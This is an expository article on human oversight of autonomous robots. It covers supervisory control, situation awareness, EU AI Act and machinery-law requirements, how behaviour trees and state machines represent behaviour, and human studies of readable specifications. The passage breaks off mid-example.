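# Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems Through Readable Behaviour Models

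## What human oversight of an autonomous system requires

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions, such as a mobile robot, a vehicle or a software agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer). Human oversight is the work people do to keep such a system within safe and intended limits. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching the system and stepping in when needed. Some autonomous systems follow a behaviour model, an explicit and readable description that determines or constrains which action the system takes and when. It can be a behaviour tree (a branching structure of conditions and actions), a state machine (a set of named states with rules for moving between them) or a written plan. Supervisors have varied tasks, and whether a behaviour model helps depends on the task.

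Suppose a wheeled robot carries pallets from a warehouse's loading dock to its racks at night. Its behaviour model has three rules in order of priority. If a person is within two metres, the robot stops. If the battery is below 20 per cent, it drives to the charger. Otherwise it delivers the next pallet. One supervisor, who also has paperwork to do, sits in a control room with a floor map, camera pictures and a stop button. At two in the morning the robot, still loaded, leaves its delivery route and turns into aisle 4, where a colleague is unloading boxes by hand next to a fire exit.

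Oversight should begin before the robot goes into service, when someone checks it by reading the rules, running tests and looking for situations in which the rules lead to bad outcomes. During the night, the supervisor has to notice that the robot has left its route and then understand why it turned. A low battery would make the turn correct, while an error in the robot's estimate of its own position would make it a fault, and the two look alike on the floor map. The supervisor needs to know the cause to decide whether and how to intervene, since a stop that is harmless in an open bay can block an exit in an aisle. In the morning, someone reviews the record of the night and works out whether to change the rules, the map or the staffing.

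These jobs often fall to different people. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends heavily on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. In the warehouse, for example, a night supervisor who finds a bad rule needs a way to reach the engineer who can change it.

Overseeing a system differs from watching it because an overseer can act. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve articles on human work with automated systems and found that the literature treats oversight as supervising, monitoring and intervening. Transparency, meaning an interface that lets people see into the system, overlaps with oversight but is not enough for it. An overseer needs what they call epistemic access, enough knowledge to understand how the system operates,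 and also causal power, the ability to change what happens. A stop button alone gives the warehouse supervisor causal power but no understanding of the robot, while even a perfect diagram of the robot's rules would not let the supervisor stop it.

Institutions can undermine human oversight. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, argues that an override provides little assurance if people understand it poorly, if their employer discourages its use or if they have no time to use it. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government, was writing mainly about automated decisions on people's applications and entitlements, but the conditions apply to robots with little change. For example, a supervisor whose manager complains about every stopped pallet has less causal power over the robot than its controls would otherwise provide.

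### Approving each action, or watching with the power to stop

The warehouse arrangement is an example of supervisory control. The robot's computer uses sensor readings to control the motors many times a second, while a person sets the goals, monitors the result and occasionally intervenes. Someone who steers the robot by joystick is using remote control, and has little use for a behaviour model because they make the choices themselves.

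Supervisory control can take different forms. Under an approval scheme, the robot's software proposes an action and waits until the supervisor agrees. Under a watching scheme, the robot acts unless someone stops it. People often call approval "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop", but they use the terms loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace the term to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Because the label covers so many arrangements, asking what the robot does when the supervisor does nothing is a better way to tell schemes apart.

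If a robot needs approval for each action, it stops when its supervisor is inattentive, whereas a robot that is only watched keeps running with nobody in charge. Approval is probably safer for rare, irreversible actions, but it does not scale to frequent ones. A robot that selected a new action every second would send its supervisor 28,800 requests in an eight-hour shift, and people who face a stream of requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

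A behaviour model lets the supervisor approve larger units of behaviour. The supervisor can approve "drive to the charger" once instead of approving each turn of the wheels, or approve the charging rule before the shift and then watch for cases where it goes wrong. Approving the rule in advance moves much of the work to a time when nobody is in a hurry. It also makes the early check more important, because one approval covers every time the rule is applied.

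### Situation awareness and the ironies of automation

A supervisor who watches a system and can stop it provides effective oversight only if they have a correct picture of what is going on. Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with machines, call this situation awareness. Its best-known model, from Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status (IEEE, *Situational Awareness*).

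In the warehouse, perception means seeing that the robot has left its route and that its battery is at 18 per cent. Comprehension means understanding that the charging rule has taken priority over the delivery. Projection means predicting that in about half a minute the robot will come within two metres of the colleague in aisle 4 and stop, and that if the colleague keeps working there, it will stay, with a full pallet across the fire exit, until its battery runs out. Cameras and maps support perception well but help much less with comprehension and projection. To predict from the robot's turn that it will stop there and stay, the supervisor needs to know the rules, which is the most direct reason to think a readable behaviour model might help.

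A supervisor who has the rules available may not consult them in time. Endsley identified attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and a supervisor doing paperwork is already using some of both. For automated driving, Saghafian and colleagues cite a review which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over control. The figure comes from cars and may not hold for a control room. But if the warehouse supervisor needed about as long, recovering from the paperwork would take up almost the whole half minute before they had read any rules.

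Automation itself wears down the abilities that oversight requires. In the classic statement of this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial process control and argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator that it was meant to eliminate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, define an irony in this sense as a solution that increases a problem it was meant to reduce.

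Bainbridge argues that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, which tend to be the routine parts, and leave abnormal conditions to the operator. The operator's remaining work is monitoring, which is dull, and taking over when something has gone wrong, which is hard. The machine now does the routine work that used to maintain the operator's skill and feel for the process. The operator must therefore do the most difficult part of the job with the least recent practice, and may first have to find out what state the process is in. Better automation makes takeovers rarer, which reduces practice further. This leads to Bainbridge's paradox that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

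This is an argument about how jobs change, and the five-page paper that makes it reports no experiment of its own that would settle the matter. Later work supports the same conclusion. Saghafian and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", a term from Endsley's later research, in which more reliable automation makes people less vigilant and so less able to intervene. They also report, from a study of remote ship monitoring, that experienced operators were better at holding back from unnecessary interventions and at handling several alarms at once. But that experience came from the kind of hands-on work that automation takes away. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents built on language models, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own habits,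 so the claim about agents is plausible but not yet well established.

A readable behaviour model only partly escapes the irony. It can shorten the time a supervisor needs to work out what the robot is doing, and people can rehearse with it on quiet nights by asking what the robot would do if the charger were occupied or the aisle were full. The remedies in *Ironies of Automation* include better displays, instruction and advice to the operator, and relief from workload, and a behaviour model fits among the displays. But reading the robot's charging rule, however often, does not by itself give a supervisor practice in tasks such as moving a loaded robot away from a fire exit under pressure.

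### What makes a behaviour model explicit and inspectable

Every controller produces behaviour, but few contain an identifiable description of it. In a conventional program, the code that decides when a robot recharges may be spread across many files and mixed with code for radio messages and motor currents. In a neural network, the decision depends on numerical weights, none of which represents "battery low". A behaviour model is explicit when its rules for selecting actions exist as a separate object, such as a file or a diagram, that a person can open without running the robot. It is inspectable when a person can use it to trace from a situation to an action, and from an action back to the conditions that led to it.

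The robot must also run on the model, or at least within its limits. If engineers have changed the code since the manual's flow chart was drawn, a supervisor who trusts the chart will predict the wrong behaviour, however clear the chart is. Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed model or explanation matches what drives the system. A model that the robot's software executes directly starts with a large advantage in faithfulness over a description written afterwards.

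Even a faithful model describes behaviour only down to a certain level of detail. The charging rule in the warehouse calls a skill, a low-level ability such as driving to a point, and treats it as a single action. The driving skill chooses the route, so a supervisor who reads the rule can tell that the robot will go to the charger, but not that it will go through aisle 4. The model is accurate, but it doesn't include the route, which was the detail that mattered that night.

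The same night shows why engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its stated specification, while validation checks that the specification and the resulting behaviour are what people want. Suppose engineers test the robot a thousand times, and it always heads for the charger below 20 per cent and always stops within two metres of a person. It has passed those verification tests, but it has also just parked a pallet in front of a fire exit while obeying both rules. Nobody had written down that exits must stay clear, so no test against the specification could have caught the problem. Computers can do much of the verification when the model is precise enough. Validation needs someone who knows the warehouse, and that person is often not a programmer, so readability matters most there.

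Writing on this subject often runs together three properties that can come apart: precise semantics, readability and usefulness for oversight.

A model has precise semantics when its notation determines which actions are allowed next in any situation, leaving no room for two readers (or two computers) to disagree. A precise model can still be hard for people to read. For example, a trained neural network is precise, since the same inputs and weights give the same results, but hardly anyone can read one.

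A model is readable when people with a stated amount of training can follow it and correctly predict what it will produce. The definition specifies training because a diagram that is obvious to a robotics engineer may baffle a shift manager. An instruction such as "keep out of busy aisles" is readable to almost everybody but has no precise meaning until someone defines "busy".

Usefulness for oversight is harder to achieve. A model is useful when supervisors who have it do some part of their work better than those who don't, such as finding a bad rule before deployment, noticing a fault sooner, or leaving alone a robot whose behaviour only looks wrong. A behaviour tree with two thousand nodes may be precise and readable branch by branch but still not help a supervisor who has only thirty seconds. A small tree may leave out the one fact the supervisor needs, as the charging rule did.

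Each property requires a different kind of evidence. Mathematicians can establish that a notation has precise semantics through definitions and proofs. Testing readability requires experiments in which people answer questions about a model. Testing usefulness requires experiments that measure how well people supervise a system. People may not understand a model even if it has been proved unambiguous, and someone who scores well on a comprehension quiz may still fail to act in time when supervising.

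### What European law requires of a supervisor's tools

The European Union has two laws that bear directly on these questions. Parts of both already apply, but as of December 2026 the provisions that concern a supervisor do not. The broader law is the AI Act. Under its provision on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

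- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the operation, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

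The list in Article 14 covers epistemic access and causal power fairly completely, but it is qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate". The duty is to enable people to do these things, which is weaker than a duty to show that they can. Crick cites a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, in which Green argued that such policies often assign people functions they cannot reliably perform and may give false reassurance about flawed systems. The wording of Article 14 does not rule out the same outcome.

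The Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

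Besides changing the date, the omnibus moved the EU's machinery law, which covers warehouse robots, to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery law, through secondary legislation that has to apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation also has its own legislation, so the supervisor of a survey drone would have to consult different rules.

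Until then, the warehouse supervisor's position depends on the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), whose safety requirements apply from 20 January 2027. It is the more concrete of the two texts. It defines a supervisor as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, and requires such machinery, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function". This is a device for remote, "non permanent" surveillance that lets the supervisor receive information or alerts and give limited orders.

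The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and so cannot use it to rewrite the charging rule in the middle of a shift. Even the permitted actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The supervisor must get a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, as well as alerts to unforeseen or dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require intervention. An alert to an impending danger helps with projection, the hardest of Endsley's levels. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

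Two further provisions resemble a reply to Bainbridge. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders remotely, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the supervisor to perform them. Designers must also take ergonomic principles into account, including "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". These rules are sensible, but they still leave the supervisor with the work Bainbridge described: intervening on rare occasions in situations the designers did not foresee.

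The regulation provides only limited support for later review. Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", broadly machinery that learns, must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. However, they are kept exclusively to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so this requirement gives a supervisor who wants to know why the robot turned into aisle 4 no right to see them.

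Neither Article 14 nor the machinery regulation's provisions on supervision mention a behaviour tree, a state machine or any other form of behaviour model. Article 14 refers only to "the interpretation tools and methods available". The machinery regulation comes closer. A clause on ergonomics requires designers, where relevant, to adapt a machine so that it communicates its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". A behaviour model is an obvious way to meet that requirement, but the clause covers only machinery with self-evolving behaviour that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. A robot that runs on three fixed rules may well fall outside it, even though its behaviour would be easier to explain than most.

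## How behaviour trees, state machines and plans represent behaviour

The warehouse robot follows one of the simplest behaviour models, an ordered list of conditions and actions. Its software repeatedly scans the list from the top, and the robot carries out the action paired with the first condition that holds. Roboticists call such a list a teleo-reactive program. It handles priorities well, but a job with several steps is harder to write this way because the designer has to find a condition for every step that shows how far the job has got. State machines and behaviour trees, the two forms that robotics developers use most, can express both steps and priorities.

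*Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can illustrate both forms. It drives to a pick station, tries up to three times to pick up an object, drives to a place station and puts the object down. If its battery falls below 30 per cent at any point, it drives to a charger, charges fully and then carries on with the job.

### State machines

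A state machine is in exactly one of its states at a time, and events move it from one state to another. *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2020) defines it as a list of six items, (Q, q₀, Σ, A, δ, ℓ). Q is a finite set of states and q₀ is the initial state. Σ is the set of possible inputs, or events, and A is the set of actions. The transition function δ: Σ × Q → Q gives the next state for each input and current state, and ℓ: Q → A assigns an action to each state. The robot starts in q₀ and carries out that state's action until an input arrives for which δ gives a different state.

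Leaving failed grasps aside, the pick-and-place robot needs five states:

```
     start
       |
       v
 Move to pick --arrived--> Pick --picked--> Move to place --arrived--> Place
       ^                                                                 |
       +-----------------------------placed------------------------------+

 Move to pick ---+
 Pick -----------+
 Move to place --+--battery below 30%--> Recharge
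 Place ----------+

 Recharge --battery full, object in gripper--> Move to place
 Recharge --battery full, gripper empty------> Move to pick
```

With six inputs, δ has 30 entries, and ten of them change the state. Four of those ten encode the same rule, that a low battery takes priority over work.

This repetition is the main weakness of state machines. Each of N states can have a transition to every other state, which makes N(N − 1) possible transitions, or 20 for five states and 2,450 for fifty. If states can also transition to themselves, the total is N². Few machines use all possible transitions, but a robot that has to respond to events at any moment uses many. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, trace the problem to engineers writing the transitions inside the states, which makes each state depend on the existence and abilities of others. To add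 an emergency shut-down to the pick-and-place machine, an engineer would have to edit all five existing states.

Hierarchy reduces the number of transitions. A composite state contains other states, and a transition from the composite applies to everything inside it. If the engineer puts the four working states into a composite called Work, one "battery below 30%" transition replaces four. The reduction grows with the number of states. Twelve states that must all be reachable from one another need 132 transitions, but three groups of four need only 12 inside each group and 6 between the groups, for a total of 42. This works only if the states in a group share the same exit conditions and destinations. The return from Recharge doesn't fit, because it leads to different states inside Work depending on what the gripper holds. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino,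 Förster and colleagues, 2025) adds that engineers often build hierarchies by hand, which moves the difficulty into the inner layers without removing it.

### Behaviour trees

Computer game programmers, who had to combine large sets of character behaviours before roboticists faced a similar task, developed behaviour trees in response to these drawbacks. The robot's software evaluates the tree at regular intervals, and each evaluation, or tick, starts at the root. Every node that receives the tick promptly returns one of three values to its parent: success, failure or running.

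The leaves of the tree are conditions and actions. A condition tests something, such as the battery level, and returns success or failure. An action calls a skill and returns running for as long as the skill is under way. The inner nodes decide which leaves receive the tick:

- A sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that returns failure or running, passing that value up. It succeeds only if all its children succeed.
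- A selector, which many authors call a fallback, also goes from left to right but stops at the first child that returns success or running. It fails only if all its children fail.
- A parallel node ticks all its N children and succeeds once M of them succeed, where the designer chooses M. It fails once N − M + 1 have failed, because M successes are then out of reach.
- A decorator has one child and changes how that child runs or what it returns, for example by repeating a failed action.

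Nodes share data through a blackboard, a common store of named values. When the pick-and-place robot drives anywhere, one action looks up the target's position, another plans a path and a third follows it. The blackboard usually stores the position and the path between these actions. The diagram normally leaves these values out, so it does not show the route, just as the warehouse robot's charging rule does not.

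Drawn as a tree, the robot's behaviour looks like this, with "memory" marking sequences that store their position between ticks:

```
Selector
|-- Sequence (memory): recharge
|   |-- Condition: battery below 30%?
|   |-- Move to charger
|   `-- Charge until full
`-- Sequence (memory): pick and place
    |-- Move to pick station
    |-- Retry up to 3 times
    |   `-- Pick object
    |-- Move to place station
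    `-- Place object
```

Suppose the tree ticks once a second and the robot starts work with its battery at 31 per cent.

| Tick | Battery | What happens | Root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | The battery condition fails, so the recharge branch fails. The selector ticks the other branch, and the robot sets off for the pick station. | running |
| 40 | 30% | The condition fails again, since 30 is not below 30. The robot has arrived, so the sequence starts the grasp within the same tick. | running |
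| 52 | 30% | The gripper misses the object, and the retry node starts the grasp again. | running |
| 60 | 30% | The grasp succeeds, and the robot sets off for the place station. | running |
| 75 | 29% | The condition succeeds. The recharge branch starts the drive to the charger and returns running, so the selector halts the drive to the place station. | running |
| 110 | 29% | The robot reaches the charger and starts charging. | running |
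| 210 | 31% | Charging continues. The recharge sequence has stored its position, so it ticks the charging action without testing the condition again. | running |
| 3,700 | 100% | Charging succeeds, so the recharge branch and the selector succeed. | success |
| 3,701 | 100% | The condition fails, and the selector ticks the pick-and-place branch, which resumes the drive to the place station. | running |

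The battery condition appears once, and its priority comes from its position on the left. To add an emergency shut-down, an engineer would put a new branch to its left and leave the rest unchanged.

### The formal definition, and why some nodes need memory

Ögren and Sprague define a behaviour tree Tᵢ as a pair (uᵢ, rᵢ). Let x stand for the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and X for the set of all such states. The controller uᵢ gives the command for the robot's motors in each state, and rᵢ gives the return value. The return value divides X into a success region Sᵢ, a failure region Fᵢ and a running region Rᵢ. Two trees combine into a larger tree T₀ as follows:

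- Sequence(T₁, T₂): if x is in S₁, then u₀ = u₂ and r₀ = r₂. Otherwise u₀ = u₁ and r₀ = r₁.
- Selector(T₁, T₂): if x is in F₁, then u₀ = u₂ and r₀ = r₂. Otherwise u₀ = u₁ and r₀ = r₁.

The result is another pair of the same kind, so the rules apply at every level and an engineer can analyse a branch without looking at the rest of the tree.

By this definition, the selector runs the pick-and-place branch whenever x is in F₁, the region where recharging fails. That region includes states with a healthy battery, but also states in which the battery is at 29 per cent and something blocks the route to the charger. The robot then goes back to carrying objects even though its battery is low. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) describes the general problem that a failure can mean either that a condition is false or that an action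 went wrong, and the parent node receives the same value in both cases. The paper recommends testing both the condition and its negation. In this example, the designer would put "battery at 30% or more?" in front of the pick-and-place branch, so that every tick tests it before running the branch.

In this definition the command depends only on the present state, so the tree has no memory. Biggar and colleagues call such a model reactive. Their test is that an observer who has the model and sees the present situation should be able to predict the robot's response without knowing what happened earlier. This is useful for a supervisor who has not been watching the robot continuously.

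But a purely reactive version of the pick-and-place sequence can't work. By definition, a sequence succeeds only in states where all its children succeed at once, so S₀ = S₁ ∩ S₂ for two children. "Move to pick station" succeeds when the robot is at the pick station, and "Move to place station" succeeds when it is at the place station, but no state satisfies both. As soon as the robot left the pick station with its object, the next tick would send it back.

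The recharge branch has a related problem. Without memory, the robot would stop charging as soon as the battery reached 30 per cent, leave, drop to 29 per cent and return. Biggar and colleagues analyse the same problem in a robot with a 10 per cent threshold. One fix is to store a hidden variable called "recharging", but an observer who sees a half-full battery can't tell what the robot will do, and the diagram doesn't show when the variable changes. Biggar and colleagues prefer to put a small state machine above the tree, with one state for recharging and one for everything else, so that the memory is visible.

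A more common remedy is a node with memory, which records the running child and starts there at the next tick. Memory solves the problem of the robot leaving the pick station, but it can make the robot skip a step that is no longer complete. If the battery drops during the grasp, the robot drives to the charger. A sequence that has kept its position then resumes with "Pick object" while the robot is still at the charger. The later discussion of checks before deployment covers a fault of this kind in a drone's memory nodes.

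Conditions can do the same job without memory. Iovino and colleagues build their trees backwards from the goal, giving each action a condition that tests whether its result already holds. Such a tree tests whether the object is in the gripper, and the robot fetches it if not. The tree then tests whether the robot is at the delivery point. The gripper test has to come first. If the location test came first, the robot would drive to the delivery point, set off for the object, and turn back as soon as it had left the delivery point, repeating this indefinitely.

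### The same diagram in different libraries

Whether a node has memory therefore changes what the robot does, and software libraries handle memory differently. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* (Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) compares the names given to nodes with and without memory. In Colledanchise and Ögren's standard textbook, a plain "sequence" or "fallback" has no memory. In BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, nodes with those names do have memory, and the versions without it are called "ReactiveSequence" and "ReactiveFallback". *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) found that some libraries supported only nodes with memory.

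An engineer might build the pick-and-place tree from a diagram that marks the root only as a selector. With a plain fallback in BehaviorTree.CPP, the root records that the pick-and-place branch is running and ticks that branch directly. It doesn't tick the battery condition until the branch succeeds or fails, even if the charge falls to 29 per cent or lower. According to its documentation, the Python library py_trees lets the engineer configure selectors and sequences with or without memory, so the outcome there depends on that setting. With memory off at the root, the robot turns for the charger at tick 75.

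Two sequence nodes with memory can behave differently after an interruption. In Ghiorzi and colleagues' code for a sequence with memory, halting stops the running child but leaves the stored position unchanged. This matches Ghzouli and colleagues' description, in which the robot skips completed steps after recharging. In version 2.1 of py_trees, a sequence resumes only if it was running on the previous tick, and a higher-priority branch stops the lower one when it takes over. The sequence therefore starts from the beginning after the robot recharges, and the robot drives to the pick station with an object already in its gripper.

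The meaning of a name can even change within one library. In version 4 of BehaviorTree.CPP, a sequence does not tick earlier children again after a child returns running (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*). Older documentation of the same class, hosted by the Robot Operating System (ROS), a software framework for robots, gives the opposite rule. According to the ROS pages, the library also raises an error by default if a reactive sequence contains more than one action that takes time to finish.

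A diagram can thus look complete without fully specifying the behaviour. Even the file that a library loads may not fully specify it. *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020) points out that the node types, and therefore the XML file in BehaviorTree.CPP, do not contain the model's entire meaning. Supervisors need the library's name, its version and each node's memory setting next to the diagram, or a display that shows memory explicitly.

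### Measuring the two forms against each other

Iovino and colleagues made the most detailed structural comparison of behaviour trees and state machines. They programmed a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base to fetch a cube, building the program in both forms from the same skills. They then added recharging when the battery fell below 20 per cent and docking at the end. In a larger task, the robot searched for and fetched five cubes. They also ran the one-cube task with recharging and docking on a real robot. The robot behaved similarly under both forms, so the differences are in the models.

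They measured branching with cyclomatic complexity, a + s − n + 1, where a is the number of arcs, s the number of end points and n the number of nodes. They also used graph edit distance, the smallest number of additions, removals and replacements of nodes and arcs needed to turn one diagram into another. As a stand-in for readability, they counted the graphical elements in each diagram.

| Task | Cyclomatic complexity (tree / machine) | Graphical elements (tree / machine) | Edits for the last addition (tree / machine) |
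|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 1 / 14 | 27 / 24 | – |
| With recharging | 1 / 20 | 35 / 32 | 8 / 8 |
| With recharging and docking | 1 / 24 | 41 / 38 | 6 / 8 |
| Five cubes, with docking | 1 / 68 | 153 / 114 | – |
| Five cubes, with docking and recharging | 1 / 92 | 159 / 140 | 6 / 26 |

The last column is the best evidence for trees. Adding recharging to the small task took eight edits in either form, but in the large one it took 6 for the tree and 26 for the machine, because every existing state needed a new transition. (For docking, the paper's table gives the machine eight edits and its text six.)

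The other columns should be read with more caution. Every behaviour tree has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 because of how the measure treats trees, so the score cannot distinguish a tree of 14 nodes from one of 80. The state machine had fewer graphical elements in every task. The tree had fewer only of the "active" elements, those an engineer manipulates separately, with 80 against 140 in the largest task. The results also depend on the designs the researchers chose. A hierarchical state machine built to imitate a tree required only local edits, but by their formula it would need about 141 elements for the one-cube task, where the tree needs 27.

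State machines do better in several situations. A tree offers no advantage for a fixed sequence that never has to react to surprises. For a short task in a controlled setting, Iovino and colleagues expect a state machine to be easier to design, especially for beginners. They also think it is easier to follow while the robot runs, since the active state has a limited set of exits, whereas any tick of a tree can switch the robot to a distant branch. They argue that an operator would need more training to follow a tree, although highlighting the running node helps.

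This seems to contradict Biggar and colleagues, who consider reactive trees more predictable. The two groups make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Someone who can see the battery level and the gripper can predict a reactive tree's next action from its conditions, while someone who knows only that the robot is in "Move to place" can predict more from a state machine. Neither group tested its view on people.

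A system can also combine these forms. Iovino and colleagues describe a system for autonomous mining in which operators switch between the modes of a state machine, and a behaviour tree runs inside each mode. Operators choose from a short list of modes, and engineers keep a structure they can extend.

### Task networks, process diagrams and agents with beliefs

Other notations make explicit some things that behaviour trees and state machines leave implicit. Filippone and colleagues compared both forms with hierarchical task networks and with Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard for drawing workflows. They modelled 11 robot missions in all four notations and invited 83 specialists to judge the results. Most of the 29 who replied agreed with how the researchers had matched each notation's elements to control structures and mission concepts.

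A hierarchical task network shows how a goal breaks down into actions. "Deliver the object", for example, is a compound task, which methods split into smaller tasks until only actions the robot can perform directly remain. Each method can have preconditions, so a reader can see which alternatives exist and when each applies. The planner usually breaks down the task before the robot moves. The notation has no symbol for an event such as a sudden drop in battery level, so the software that carries out the plan must detect the drop and request a new plan.

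Of the four notations, BPMN shows most clearly who does what. Each participant has a separate area of the diagram, called a pool, and explicit symbols mark messages, errors and events. In the pick-and-place example, a battery event drawn on the edge of the delivery process could interrupt it, and a message could inform the supervisor in a neighbouring pool. The other three notations hide communication inside the actions. But BPMN has more than 200 distinct elements, and few roboticists use it.

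The notations also differ in how they handle two conditions that hold at once, for example when the robot reaches the place station just as its battery drops below 30 per cent. In a behaviour tree, the leftmost branch has priority. In BPMN, an exclusive choice takes the first condition that is true. In state machines and task networks, the modeller must make sure that the conditions exclude each other, or the model will be ambiguous.

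Belief-desire-intention agents, which the comparison leaves out, record what the agent takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and which plans it has committed to. At tick 75, the pick-and-place robot would hold the belief that its battery is at 29 per cent, the desire to have the object at the place station and the intention to drive to the charger. A supervisor could see that the robot has not given up the delivery. If the battery sensor is wrong, the supervisor could see the false belief, whereas a behaviour tree would show only that a condition succeeded. The agent's next action is harder to determine from these records because it depends on how the software selects among its plans.

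All these models contain only the responses that a designer or planning method has provided for, so a reader can learn little from them about how the system will behave in other situations. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a review of 31 studies, concluded that ordinary behaviour trees are not enough when a robot has to restructure its behaviour while running, reason under uncertainty or learn.

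### Rules that constrain behaviour without producing it

Trees, state machines and plans produce behaviour: given a situation, they yield an action. A rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, only divides possible runs of the robot into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a rule for the pick-and-place robot could be:

always (battery below 30% → within 120 seconds, robot at charger)

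The run in the table satisfies this rule, since the battery drops below 30 per cent at tick 75 and the robot arrives at tick 110. A robot that never left the charger would satisfy it too. The rule doesn't mention objects or stations, and it isn't enough on its own to predict what the robot will do next. But it gives a supervisor a statement about every moment of every run, which is tedious to extract from a tree. The version of the tree with memory at its root can break the rule, though its diagram may look the same.

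Some temporal logics also measure the margin by which a run satisfies a rule. In signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change continuously, the score for an "always" rule is the smallest margin over the period. If the battery must always stay above 10 per cent and its lowest level was 24 per cent, the score is 14 percentage points.

Engineers can generate a behaviour tree from temporal-logic rules or check an existing tree against them. *BT-TL-DMPs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach, using rules in signal temporal logic to specify what the robot must achieve and the generated tree to determine how. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) takes the second.

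## How well people understand these models

Many researchers present temporal-logic rules as a way to make autonomous systems understandable to people, but finding out whether people can read the rules takes experiments. The researchers reasonably argue that every symbol in a rule stands for something definite, such as a battery level, and that the rules are often short enough to put into words. This shows only that the rules have precise semantics.

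Few experiments have tested how well people understand these models. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a publication database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal rules. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none reported an experiment in which anyone except the authors tried to interpret the rules.

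The wider field of explainable AI has a similar gap. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues, including Siu, collected 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent, included any human study. That percentage may overstate the neglect, since a paper can contain such a keyword without offering anyone an explanation. But even among the 253 papers whose wording suggested an evaluation with people, only about half included one.

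### Deciding whether a set of rules is safe

Siu and colleagues ran the kind of experiment they had looked for and not found. They recruited 62 adults from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases that the software picked at random from a set of 60.

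Each case showed the starting map of a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, meaning a set of rules that every plan of the blue team had to satisfy. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
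- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as structured English with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. Their task was validation rather than verification, because they had to compare the rules with what the blue side wanted.

The following is an invented item of the same kind. A blue robot starts at square B. In each time step, it can wait or move one square up, down, left or right. It picks up the flag by entering square F. It wins if it brings the flag back to the left-hand column by time 20 without entering the red player's square, R.

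```
y=3    .    .    .    .    .
y=2    B    .    R    .    F
y=1    .    .    .    .    .
      x=1  x=2  x=3  x=4  x=5
```

As a formula, with F for "at some time in the interval" and G for "at every time in the interval", the specification is:

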